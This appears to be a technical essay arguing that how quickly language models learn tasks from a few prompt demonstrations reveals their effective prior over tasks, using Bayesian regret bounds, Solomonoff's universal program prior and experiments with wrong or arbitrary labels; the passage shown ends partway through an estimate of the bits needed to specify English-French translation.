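# What few-shot learning speed reveals about a language model's prior over tasks

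## The argument and the ideas it needs

A language model predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. The prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt doesn't say that the task is to give nationalities and many other words could follow a physicist's name.

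Such speed is a clue to what the model brought to the prompt. A learner with no initial leaning towards rules about nationality would need far more than two lines to settle on one. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a learner begins with a universal program prior, which gives some initial probability to every rule a computer could follow, and less of it to rules that need longer programs. To learn a task, this learner needs roughly as many bits of evidence as the shortest program for the task has.
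2. A few worked examples seem to supply far fewer bits than that.
3. Language models nevertheless learn many tasks from a few worked examples.
4. So a language model behaves as if it had started with much more probability on those tasks than a universal program prior gives them.

### Learning from a prompt

A task is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that assigns answers to inputs. For example, the nationality rule assigns "Polish" to "Marie Curie". A demonstration is an input-answer pair in the prompt. In-context learning occurs when material in the prompt improves a model's performance at a task without changing its weights.

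Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made few-shot learning widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as its prompt could hold. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, changes the model's weights and takes thousands of labelled examples or more. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. These scores form a short learning curve, which is a model's accuracy or loss as a function of the number of demonstrations. GPT-3 achieved most of its accuracy without any demonstrations. It did poorly on some other tasks however many demonstrations it had. For example, it did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense.

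### Evidence counted in bits

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a learner considers only two rules for what follows a name, a nationality rule and an occupation rule, and starts with odds of 1 to 8 in favour of the nationality rule. The nationality rule gives the actual answer in each demonstration a probability of 0.8, and the occupation rule gives it 0.1. (The numbers are invented.) When the first demonstration's answer is "German", the learner multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8, which makes them even. A second demonstration of the same strength raises them to 8 to 1.

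Logarithms to base 2 turn the multiplication into addition:

log₂(new odds) = log₂(old odds) + log₂(probability of the answer under nationality ÷ probability under occupation)

Each doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence, so each of these demonstrations supplies three bits. The prior weight of a hypothesis is the probability the learner gives it before seeing the demonstrations, here 1/9.

The learner can average the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each by its current probability, instead of choosing one rule before it answers. This average is called a Bayesian mixture. In the example, the mixture gives the right answer a probability of 0.18 before any demonstration, 0.45 after one, 0.72 after two and 0.79 after three. This learning curve rises steeply even though only the weights on the rules change.

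Log loss scores such predictions by taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the answer that occurred, so a probability of 0.45 gives a loss of about 1.15 bits. Regret is how much more log loss a learner incurs than a predictor that knew the task from the start. Sterkenburg proves in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that a mixture's regret never exceeds minus the logarithm of the task's prior weight.

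The argument about language models uses this arithmetic in reverse. A learner with 1,024 equally probable rules needs about ten bits of evidence to make one of them as probable as all the others combined. If ten bits brought a learner to even odds on a task, then, the task must have had a prior probability of about one in a thousand. Probabilities sum to one, so at most about a thousand mutually exclusive tasks can have had a prior that high. A learner can't start out ready to learn every task fast, so it matters which tasks a model learns fast and which it learns slowly.

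### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed a starting point that rules out nothing a computer could calculate. He based the initial probability of a sequence of symbols on the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, print that sequence. Shorter inputs count for more. His paper contained few rigorous results, and Sterkenburg credits the mathematician Leonid Levin with putting the idea on a firm footing around 1970. In modern notation the probability of a string x is

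M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. One can picture a machine that receives coin flips as its program. The flips spell out a particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries, and a particular 21-bit program half as often.

The description length of a task is the number of bits in its shortest program, relative to a chosen programming language. A universal program prior gives a task with description length L a weight of roughly 2^(−L). The rule "spell the word backwards" has a short description, because a few instructions handle every word. If 1,000 words have been sorted into groups A and B by coin flips, the task of naming each word's group has a description length of around 1,000 bits, because almost certainly no program can reproduce the answers in much less space than a table of them.

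The nationality rule needs even more information. A program that answers correctly for 10,000 people has to store or derive 10,000 nationalities. If there were 100 nationalities, all equally common and impossible to guess from the names, that would take about 66,000 bits. Two demonstrations supply about 13 bits of evidence for the rule over alternatives that give each nationality equal probability. Real names give hints, so the true figure would be lower than 66,000, but still far above 13. Most of that gap consists of facts about people that GPT-3 learned in training. The example is therefore better evidence that the model had knowledge than that it favoured one kind of rule over another. Tasks that need few facts, such as reversing words, allow a cleaner comparison.

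Description length can also overstate how many demonstrations a learner needs. "Spell the word backwards" and "spell the word backwards unless it has more than 40 letters" give identical answers on any ordinary test, so a learner does equally well with either. A task's agreeing set is all the hypotheses that give the same answers as the task on the demonstrations and the test questions. The combined weight of this set determines how soon the learner answers correctly. A longer and more varied test shrinks the set, so success on hundreds of questions is much stronger evidence about a prior than success on the Marie Curie question alone.

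The universal program prior serves as an ideal for comparison. No computer can calculate it exactly, so nobody could run it on the same prompts as GPT-3.

### A prior over a fixed list

Xie and colleagues start from a much narrower assumption. In their account each training document comes from a latent concept, a hidden document type that governs what tends to follow what. Short biographies, for instance, go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer from the text so far which type it is dealing with, and it can make the same inference from a prompt:

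p(answer | prompt) = the sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As demonstrations accumulate, the last factor concentrates on the biography type, and the mixture's predictions approach those of that type alone. Prompts differ from the training documents, however, because "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" where a real biography would continue with a word like "physicist". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds, given enough demonstrations, if the evidence within each demonstration outweighs the noise from these jumps. They also had to assume that the concept behind the prompt is among those that generated the training documents.

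The simplest form of this is a finite latent-concept mixture, a prior over a fixed list of tasks or document types with zero weight on everything else. If the list has 1,024 equally probable entries, about ten bits of information can identify any of them, however long a program the entry would need. A task missing from the list can't be learned from any number of demonstrations, and the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts failed on new ones. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave the first finite bounds on how many demonstrations such learning takes. They concluded that when the training text is a mixture of latent tasks, in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

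A prior can cover more than a fixed list of tasks but less than all possible programs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares small models with two ideal Bayesian learners. The first has a prior over only the tasks in the training data, and the second has a prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from. If each task is a straight-line relation with its own coefficients, the first learner can fit only the sets of coefficients that occurred in training, while the second can also fit new sets.

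A compositional prior, another intermediate case, covers combinations of familiar operations and gives longer combinations less weight. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab proposes extending the account of Xie and colleagues in this direction. It suggests that a model might join a sentence pattern to a subject that never appeared with it in training, or build new tasks from general operations such as copying and swapping. A model with this prior could quickly learn "translate the word into French and spell it backwards" even if the two steps never appeared together in training. Fast learning of ordinary translation is equally consistent with a fixed list of tasks and a compositional prior, so only less familiar tasks can distinguish them.

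### What an effective prior is

A language model's effective prior is the distribution over tasks that would make an ideal Bayesian learner behave as the trained model does at the start of a prompt. One infers it from behaviour, much as one can estimate a gambler's beliefs from the bets the gambler accepts, so the argument doesn't depend on finding a table of tasks and probabilities inside the model. A model that works out a fresh procedure for each prompt has an effective prior, as does a model that looks tasks up. The term describes the trained model, so it covers everything that training contributed and is distinct from the network's inductive biases before training.

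A language model's behaviour might not fit any prior. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a review of the early research, reports Gabriel Poesia's caution about the theory of Xie and colleagues. An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the lowest possible error rate, but a model with the same error rate might not behave like a Bayesian learner in other respects.

### Where the argument comes from

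The idea that prompts locate tasks the model already has goes back to Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021). They reasoned that a few pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French vocabulary and grammar, so a model that translates after seeing them must rely on what it has already learned. They concluded that the main function of the demonstrations is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks". If so, a well-chosen prompt without demonstrations should work about as well.

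They tested this on French-to-English translation with two sizes of GPT-3, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. With the larger model, a prompt that only labelled the two languages, each with a colon, scored 33.3 without any demonstrations. Adding one demonstration to that prompt lowered the score to 27.6, while adding ten left it almost unchanged at 33.4. Ten demonstrations in OpenAI's original format scored 27.9.

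These results come from one task, and they are mixed. With the smaller model, the colon prompt scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 for ten demonstrations in the original format. OpenAI had reported 38.3 for 64 demonstrations with a model about the size of the larger one. Demonstrations can evidently help. But it is hard to argue that the model learned French from them, and the words "French" and "English" were strong evidence about the task.

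Brown and colleagues left the question open, describing a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning a skill from scratch, with translation near the first end and perhaps unscrambling words near the second. In an interview with The Gradient, Sewon Min, who has studied which parts of a demonstration matter, took the view that demonstrations locate a task the model has already learned. Min uses "learning" to mean gaining a new ability, which requires a change in the model's weights, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. Counting in bits makes the difference one of degree, because locating a task then means learning one that had a higher prior probability than a task learned from scratch.

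None of these works presents the four steps as a single argument. The argument combines Solomonoff's prior, the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, and the location view of Reynolds and McDonell. The closest precedent is *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023), which bounds a prompt's description length and uses that bound to derive a minimum for the probability a model gives the prompt. It measures that length in a grammar that builds documents out of parts, whereas Solomonoff used a universal machine. The argument contrasts language models with Solomonoff's learner, but *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats them as practical versions of it.

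The most serious objection is that a learner with a universal program prior would also learn fast if it had already processed the training text. It would need only enough bits to specify the task given that text, a number called the task's conditional description length. Critics can also dispute that a few demonstrations carry so little information, point to unfamiliar tasks that models learn quickly, or doubt that models update as Bayesian learners do.

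## How a task's prior weight sets the evidence needed to learn it

The argument depends on a link between a task's prior weight and how much evidence a learner needs. This link follows from a few lines of algebra for a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all its hypotheses.

In the simplest set-up, the learner sees an input, assigns a probability to each possible answer, sees the right answer and moves on to the next input. Its score depends only on how well it predicts the answers, so it doesn't have to predict the inputs. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) studied this set-up for yes-or-no answers in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*. They fixed an arbitrary list of inputs in advance and left only the rule unknown.

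Prior weight here means a task's weight once the learner knows the inputs but before it sees any answers. A list of French words may already have raised the weight of translation, and an instruction can do the same. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) splits the odds between two tasks into one factor for the demonstrations and another for the prior, the instruction and the final question combined. An experimenter who counts how many demonstrations a model needs is therefore estimating a weight that already includes the instruction's effect.

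### An upper limit on regret

Let w(T) be the prior weight of task T, and let T(y) be the probability that T gives to a whole list of answers y. The mixture gives that list the probability

P(y) = the sum over hypotheses h of w(h) × h(y).

In these terms, the learner's regret on T is

R = log₂(T(y) ÷ P(y)).

T is one of the hypotheses in the sum and no term is negative, so P(y) is at least w(T) × T(y). It follows that

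R ≤ log₂(1 ÷ w(T)).

This completes Sterkenburg's proof, which requires no assumption about where the answers come from, so the limit holds for every list of answers. For a task with a prior weight of 1/1,024, the learner's regret is at most ten bits, whether it sees 20 answers or 20 million.

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes a learner's total log loss as the area under its learning curve. Regret is then the area between that curve and the curve of a predictor that already knew the task. If the task is deterministic, meaning that each input has one right answer, that predictor has zero loss, so regret equals the learner's total log loss. The prior weight limits total regret but not when it occurs. A learner may incur most of it on the first few demonstrations, or much later, when an unusual kind of input first comes up.

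The same limit applies to the number of mistakes on a deterministic task. If the learner's most probable answer is wrong, the right answer had a probability of at most one half and added at least one bit to the learner's log loss. A task with a weight of 1/1,024 therefore causes at most ten mistakes. For Solomonoff's predictor, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates the sequence. The limit is lower on average. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, shows that if yes-or-no tasks are drawn at random in proportion to the learner's own prior weights, the expected number of mistakes is at most half the expected number of bits.

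### From regret to the posterior

The posterior of a task is its probability after the learner has seen the answers. By Bayes' rule it equals w(T) × T(y) ÷ P(y). Since T(y) ÷ P(y) is 2^R,

posterior(T) = w(T) × 2^R.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives an exact identity in which a task's log posterior equals its log prior, plus the log probability of the observations under that task, minus their log probability under the mixture. The difference between the last two terms is the regret on the task, so regret equals the number of bits by which the task's log probability has risen.

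In the nationality example, the correct rule had a prior weight of 1/9. The learner's regret is 2.17 bits after one demonstration, 3.00 after two and 3.15 after three. Multiplying 1/9 by 2 raised to each of these values gives posteriors of 0.50, 0.89 and 0.98. The regret cannot exceed 3.17 bits, where the posterior would be 1.

To infer a prior weight from behaviour, one turns the identity round:

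w(T) = posterior(T) × 2^(−R).

A posterior probability can't exceed one, so the task's prior weight w(T) is at most 2^(−R), where R is the learner's regret in bits. A learner that has incurred 20 bits of regret on a task therefore gave it a prior weight of at most about one in a million, whether or not it has mastered the task by then.

Putting a minimum on T's prior weight requires both low regret and evidence that its posterior is high. Low regret isn't enough because a learner that guesses 50–50 on three yes-or-no questions has a regret of only three bits and may have learned nothing. The evidence for a high posterior is correct answers to further questions. These answers can't distinguish T from other hypotheses that would give the same ones, so they support a conclusion only about the agreeing set, which is T together with all such hypotheses.

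The identity holds for this set too. All its members give the demonstrated answers the same probability, so the learner's regret relative to each of them is the same. Adding up their weights gives

w(set) = posterior(set) × 2^(−R).

Suppose a learner incurs six bits of regret during the demonstrations and then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the complete list of right answers on a 50-question test. If all its hypotheses are deterministic, only those in the agreeing set contribute to that 0.9, because every other hypothesis gets at least one answer wrong. The set's posterior is therefore 0.9, and its prior weight was 0.9 × 2^(−6), or about 1 in 71.

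T's own weight could be far smaller than the set's. If T is "spell the word backwards unless it has more than 40 letters", nearly all of the set's weight may belong to plain reversal, and more answers about ordinary words wouldn't change that. Haussler and colleagues call the hypotheses that fit all the answers the version space, and their total prior weight its volume. Each new answer removes the hypotheses that contradict it from the version space and scales up the rest by the same factor. Two hypotheses that both fit every answer therefore keep their initial odds relative to each other.

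With probabilistic hypotheses, it is less clear which ones belong in the set, because a rule that is right 99% of the time also contributes to the learner's success. One remedy is to include every hypothesis that gives the full list of test answers a probability of at least one half. If the mixture gives the list a probability of 0.9, these hypotheses must have a combined posterior of at least 0.8, so for a deterministic task their combined prior weight was at least 0.8 × 2^(−R). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also uses the weight of a set, in a bound on the expected error of a network trained in the ordinary way. The bound depends on the prior probability of the whole set of functions that fit the training data.

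### Why the test answers need a joint probability

The 0.9 for the 50-question test is a joint probability, meaning the probability that all 50 answers are right. Separate probabilities for each answer contain less information. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands the same way up, heads or tails with equal probability. The next flip of either coin has a 0.5 chance of heads, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other.

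Forecasters who agree about the next outcome can disagree by an arbitrarily large factor about a run of outcomes. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who both put the chance of tails on the next toss at one in three. The first treats the tosses as independent, and the second believes that the coin always lands the same way up. The first therefore gives a run of n tails a probability of 1/3ⁿ, while the second gives it 1/3 however long the run. After seeing one tail, the second forecaster is certain that every later toss will be tails, while the first still puts the chance of tails on each toss at one in three.

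A learner can score well on each question separately even when the agreeing set has no weight. For example, a learner might have ten equally probable hypotheses, each wrong on a different question of a ten-question test. It gives every right answer a probability of 0.9, but no hypothesis gets the whole test right, so the joint probability is zero. Another learner, with a posterior of 0.9 on the agreeing set and 0.1 on a hypothesis that is always wrong, has the same ten separate scores but a joint probability of 0.9. Separate scores guarantee a high joint probability only when they are very high. If every right answer has a probability of 0.99, the chance of any error among ten is at most 0.1, so the joint probability is at least 0.9.

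Osband and colleagues tested seven ways of training neural networks on randomly generated classification problems. The methods' average losses were similar when they scored one answer at a time, from 0.122 to 0.130, but varied much more when they scored ten answers jointly, from 0.947 to 1.375.

An experimenter can calculate a language model's joint probability one answer at a time. They record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer to the first question, add that answer to the prompt, repeat this for each remaining question, and multiply the probabilities. *JoLT* (2025) uses this method to predict several missing entries in a row of a table, and notes that the result depends on the order of the entries. An ideal Bayesian mixture would give the same result in any order, so trying several orders is worthwhile.

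### A lower limit on the evidence

Regret measures how improbable the learner considered the correct answers, so a single answer can add a lot of it. Suppose a learner gives T a weight of 2^(−40) and divides the rest among hypotheses that all predict "yes" for the first question. If T predicts "no" and "no" is correct, T's posterior jumps to one and the learner incurs 40 bits of regret on that one answer.

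To derive a minimum number of answers, one has to assume that the learner hedges. A natural assumption is that it keeps some weight c on the hypothesis that the answers are coin flips. This hypothesis gives every list of n yes-or-no answers a probability of 2^(−n), so P(y) is at least c × 2^(−n). A deterministic task gives the right answers a probability of one. Therefore

posterior(T) = w(T) ÷ P(y) ≤ w(T) × 2^n ÷ c.

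For the posterior to reach one half, the right-hand side must be at least one half as well. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ log₂(1 ÷ w(T)) − log₂(1 ÷ c) − 1.

If w(T) is 2^(−40) and c is 2^(−5), the learner needs at least 40 − 5 − 1 = 34 answers. (P(y) includes T's own weight, which raises the minimum to 35.) The coin-flip hypothesis slows the learner down because it gives every answer a probability of one half, so no answer is very unlikely under it. Haussler and colleagues similarly show that a yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit on average if the task comes from the learner's own prior.

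The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum prior weight from the number of examples needed. If the posterior reaches one half after eight yes-or-no answers, the prior weight was at least ½ × 2^(−5) × 2^(−8) = 2^(−14), or about 1 in 16,000. As before, an experimenter can infer a high posterior only from the model's correct answers, so this minimum applies to the agreeing set.

The result depends heavily on c. If c is 2^(−20), the same success implies only that the task's weight is at least 2^(−29), a bound about 33,000 times lower. A learner that gives little weight to random answers can learn an improbable task quickly, because its other hypotheses soon make confident mistakes. Giving the learner random answers is one way to investigate c. Its regret relative to a predictor that always assigns 50–50 odds can't exceed log₂(1 ÷ c) bits, so if it keeps making confident predictions that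 add to its regret, c must be small.

### Program length and the simplest rule that works

A universal program prior gives a task with description length L a weight of about 2^(−L), so the learner's regret is at most about L bits. The prior also gives coin flips a fixed weight, because a machine that receives coin flips as its program can run a short program that copies the rest of its input to its output. This weight depends only on the length of the copying program. For a deterministic task with yes-or-no answers, the learner therefore needs about L answers, minus a constant, before the task's posterior probability is high.

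To predict the learner's success on a test, however, L should come from the simplest program in the agreeing set. The set's total prior weight is at least that of this program, and the other programs usually add little. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) notes that, for a given output, the weight of the shortest program alone is within a constant factor of the total weight of all the programs that produce it.

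A program that lists the answers in order is always in the agreeing set. For eight demonstrations and three yes-or-no test questions, the list takes 11 bits, and the instruction to copy it takes perhaps five more. The universal prior therefore gives the agreeing set a weight of at least 2^(−16), however complicated the intended task is. Success on this test implies a weight of at least 2^(−14), only four times as much. With 200 test questions, the list would take 208 bits and the program would have a weight of 2^(−213). Success after eight demonstrations would then be strong evidence against a universal prior, unless a much shorter program gives the same answers. But a program that someone has written sets only an upper limit on the shortest length, and Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that no computer program can find the shortest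 one in every case.

The simplest useful program may get some of the task's answers wrong. Grünwald's tutorial explains a method that chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total of two lengths, that of the hypothesis's description and that of the data's description given the hypothesis. This method can choose a rough rule because listing its few errors takes few bits. Suppose a task sorts words into two groups. The main rule takes 20 bits to state, and its exceptions, which affect 2% of words, take another 480. Under the hypothesis "follow the main rule, but expect it to fail 2% of the time", encoding the errors takes about 0.14 bits per answer. At that rate, including the 480 bits of exceptions shortens the total description only after about 3,400 answers. A learner with a universal program prior would reach about 98% accuracy after a few dozen demonstrations, but this would not show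 that it had given much prior weight to the full 500-bit task.

A task can also be easier to learn than its written length suggests. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi) improves on an earlier bound on the number of examples needed, which used the length of the rule in a fixed notation. The new bound uses the length of the shortest description of the learner's chosen rule for someone who already knows the target, so a wordy notation doesn't increase it.

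The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. Grünwald warns that this guarantee means little for small samples. A handful of demonstrations may supply only tens of bits, and the constant could easily be larger than that. For example, a language with a built-in instruction for reversing text needs only a very short program for "spell the word backwards". Access to the training text would also shorten many programs, which is why description length conditional on that text matters to the argument.

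### Predicting answers without identifying the task

A learner can predict well on a task T without identifying it, as long as it puts enough weight on hypotheses that answer as T does. Identifying T means giving T itself a high posterior, which can take far more evidence because the demonstrations have to rule out every rival, including those that differ from T only on rare inputs. According to *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, a learner that selects hypotheses by description length eventually finds the true one if the inputs are independent draws from a single distribution. But a person who chooses the demonstrations by hand could leave out the inputs that distinguish T from its rivals.

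Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, consider a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its examples. This rule is never longer than the true one, because the true rule fits as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs of the same kind is at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n,

where L is the description length of the true rule and n is the number of random examples. For a 40-bit rule, 308 examples guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Nothing in the proof requires the learner to have found the true rule. In their experiments on nested calculations, models that could see all the previous steps performed well on problems like those in training but collapsed on slightly longer ones. Such a model can learn a shortcut, for example copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final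 answer in the training problems.

The most probable hypothesis about the task can also give worse predictions than an average over several hypotheses. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li (2008) imagine a coin whose chance of heads is 1/3 under one hypothesis and 2/3 under another. The first hypothesis has probability 2/3 and the second has probability 1/3. The more probable hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3, but the right prediction given what the learner knows is the weighted average of the two, 4/9.

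Over many predictions, this difference can be very large. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* compares error bounds for a learner that averages over hypotheses with those for one that selects a single hypothesis by description length. For a prior weight w, the first bound grows with ln(1/w) and the second with 1/w. If w is 2^(−40), these are about 28 and a trillion. The second bound is a worst case, though some examples reach it. Slow learning therefore implies a low prior weight only if the learner averages, because one that selects a single hypothesis at a time might learn a task slowly even if it gave that task substantial weight.

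### Noise and the evidence in each demonstration

The calculation of 34 answers assumed that each demonstration supplies one bit of evidence. A demonstration supplies less when rival hypotheses predict the same answer. For example, "level" spelled backwards is still "level", so it provides no evidence for reversing over copying, while "lamp" provides a great deal. A demonstration can also supply more than one bit. If there are 17 possible answers and the learner keeps its weight c on uniform guessing among them, each demonstration supplies up to log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits, so nine can supply the 34 bits.

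Noise reduces the evidence each demonstration provides. Suppose the demonstrations of a yes-or-no task show the expected answer 90% of the time. Each expected answer then favours the task over coin flips by log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.85 bits, and each unexpected one counts against it by 2.32 bits. The average gain is 0.53 bits per demonstration, so 34 bits take about 64 demonstrations. Regret doesn't include the loss from the noise itself, because a predictor that knew the task would incur it too.

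*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests this accumulation with tasks that give the expected answer with probability 0.95 and divide the remaining 0.05 equally among 16 others. When the true task and a rival have different expected answers, a typical demonstration favours the true task by log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.003125), or about 8.2 bits. An occasional wrong answer can favour the rival by as much. The experiment gave all tasks equal prior weight and varied the average evidence per demonstration. At one setting, an ideal Bayesian learner's posterior error fell from 0.503 after one demonstration to about 1 in 100 million after 64. Settings with more evidence per demonstration reached similarly low error after fewer demonstrations.

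## How much information a few demonstrations contain

The second step of the argument is that a few demonstrations supply far fewer bits than a task's description length. A prompt's inputs, headings and the meanings of its words can all favour one task over another, as its answers can. The claim looks obvious if one counts only the answers, as the coin-flip lower bound does.

### The parts of a demonstration

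Take the demonstration "Review: The plot drags. Sentiment: negative". A learner can gain evidence from its format, from the text of the review, from the choice of "negative" as a label word, and from the pairing of this review with this label. Let T(·) and R(·) be the probabilities the learner gives to each part, given the parts before it, if the task is T or a rival R. The evidence for T over R is the sum of four terms:

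log₂(T(format) ÷ R(format)) + log₂(T(input) ÷ R(input)) + log₂(T(label words) ÷ R(label words)) + log₂(T(answer) ÷ R(answer))

The last term measures the information in the pairing of inputs with labels. If a learner gives each of two labels a probability of one half, it gains at most one bit from seeing the correct label, so 16 such demonstrations supply at most 16 bits through their pairings.

A single label word can supply nearly as much information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learner gives the word "negative" a probability of 1/2 in the label position if the task is sentiment classification and 1/10,000 otherwise. The word's first appearance then supplies 12.3 bits of evidence for sentiment classification. Later appearances add little, because the other tasks that are still plausible mostly use the same labels.

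The review is the longest part of the demonstration, but it is evidence about the task only if some tasks are more likely than others to include it. Transmitting the review might take 100 bits, but none of them help distinguish sentiment classification from genre classification if both tasks would use the same reviews. The review would still be strong evidence against a task about capital cities.

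Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show that when a model sorts sentences into two classes, almost nothing about a demonstration's sentence except its class may affect the answer. They replaced the sentence in one of six demonstrations and kept its label. The log odds between the two possible answers shifted by 4.1 bits when the new sentence came from the other class, but by only 0.1 bits when it came from the same class.

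An experimenter can use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" so that the label words give no help. Suppose a learner is considering 1,000 ways of dividing sentences into two classes, and "foo" could stand for either class, which makes 2,000 rules. A wrong rule that matches each answer half the time has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching all 12 answers in a prompt. On average, about 0.5 wrong rules remain after 12 demonstrations, and a few more demonstrations would usually leave only the right rule. So few bits are enough only because the learner already has the 1,000 distinctions and doesn't have to learn what sentiment is from the demonstrations.

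### Experiments with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried to measure the parts separately. They tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 demonstrations. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same set, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. They then removed other parts of the demonstrations, using two of the models and nine of the datasets:

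| Part | Change to the demonstrations | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Random labels from the task's own set | 0–5 points lower |
| Input text | Sentences from an unrelated collection | 3–16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Label words | Random English words as labels | 5–16 points lower with direct prediction, 0–2 with channel prediction |
| Format | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Close to the score without demonstrations, or worse |

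Direct prediction uses the probability of the label given the input, while channel prediction uses the probability of the input given the label. A channel model therefore never has to produce a label word, which may be why using random English words as labels did so little harm with channel prediction.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned during training which reviews count as positive, and that the demonstrations mainly conveyed the kind of input, the possible labels and the format. Scores also improved little beyond eight demonstrations. If their conclusion is right, a learning curve for a familiar classification task reveals little about how fast a model learns from pairings of inputs and labels.

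*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) qualifies this result, finding that averaging over datasets had hidden large differences between them. Over 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. Random labels on a two-label task are wrong half the time, so they would lower accuracy by about 15 points. This slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, on a hate-speech dataset. On most tasks with a slope below 0.1, the model struggled to beat guessing even with correct labels. Wrong labels can therefore have little effect either because the model already knew the task or because it can't do the task at all.

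*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also introduces a ratio that takes this into account:

label effect = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without demonstrations)

Suppose accuracy is 80% with correct pairings, 70% with random pairings and 60% with no demonstrations. The ratio is one half, so half of the benefit of the demonstrations depends on correct pairings.

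Demonstrations with random labels still include both label words. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the small effect of random labels and then gave all eight demonstrations the same label. When every answer was "cat", six models with up to 8 billion parameters recognised descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. This is understandable, because eight identical answers are eight bits of evidence for the rule "always answer cat" over a rule that makes both labels equally likely.

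Liu also used five nonsense words as labels, mixed at random. Four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. But eight answers that are never the name of an animal are evidence against every task whose answers are animals, so a Bayesian learner could well end up expecting another of the nonsense words. On either reading, the labels give the model a list of possible answers even when they don't help it choose among them.

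Demonstrations can make a test too easy when they include the answer. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the example of a task with four labels and five demonstrations, where a model can often be right by repeating a label it has just seen. As a check, the study also scores models on questions whose answers don't appear in the demonstrations.

Gao and Gao separated the effect of the label words' meaning from the effect of how the demonstrations paired inputs with labels. They gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters 12 demonstrations of tasks such as telling animals from food. One version of each prompt used "animal" and "food" as labels, and another swapped the two words. For each version, they measured the log odds in favour of the answer that fitted the demonstrations. Half the sum of the two measurements is the part due to the pairings, and half the difference is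 the part due to the words' ordinary meaning. The first part came to about 3.9–4.2 bits and the second to 3.2–3.9 bits.

So with natural labels, nearly half of the preference for the right answer came from what the words already meant. These figures are log odds between answers, which can differ from the log odds between tasks. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one rule will still split its probability between answers if it can't determine whether a sentence is about food.

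### Translating after three sentence pairs

English-to-French translation takes far more information to specify than a choice between a few thousand known rules. A rough estimate shows how much more. Suppose a learner knows 20,000 English words and 20,000 French words but not which go together, and that each word has exactly one partner. There are 20,000! possible pairings (20,000 × 19,999 × … × 1), so specifying the right one takes

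log₂(20,000!) ≈ 257,000 bits.

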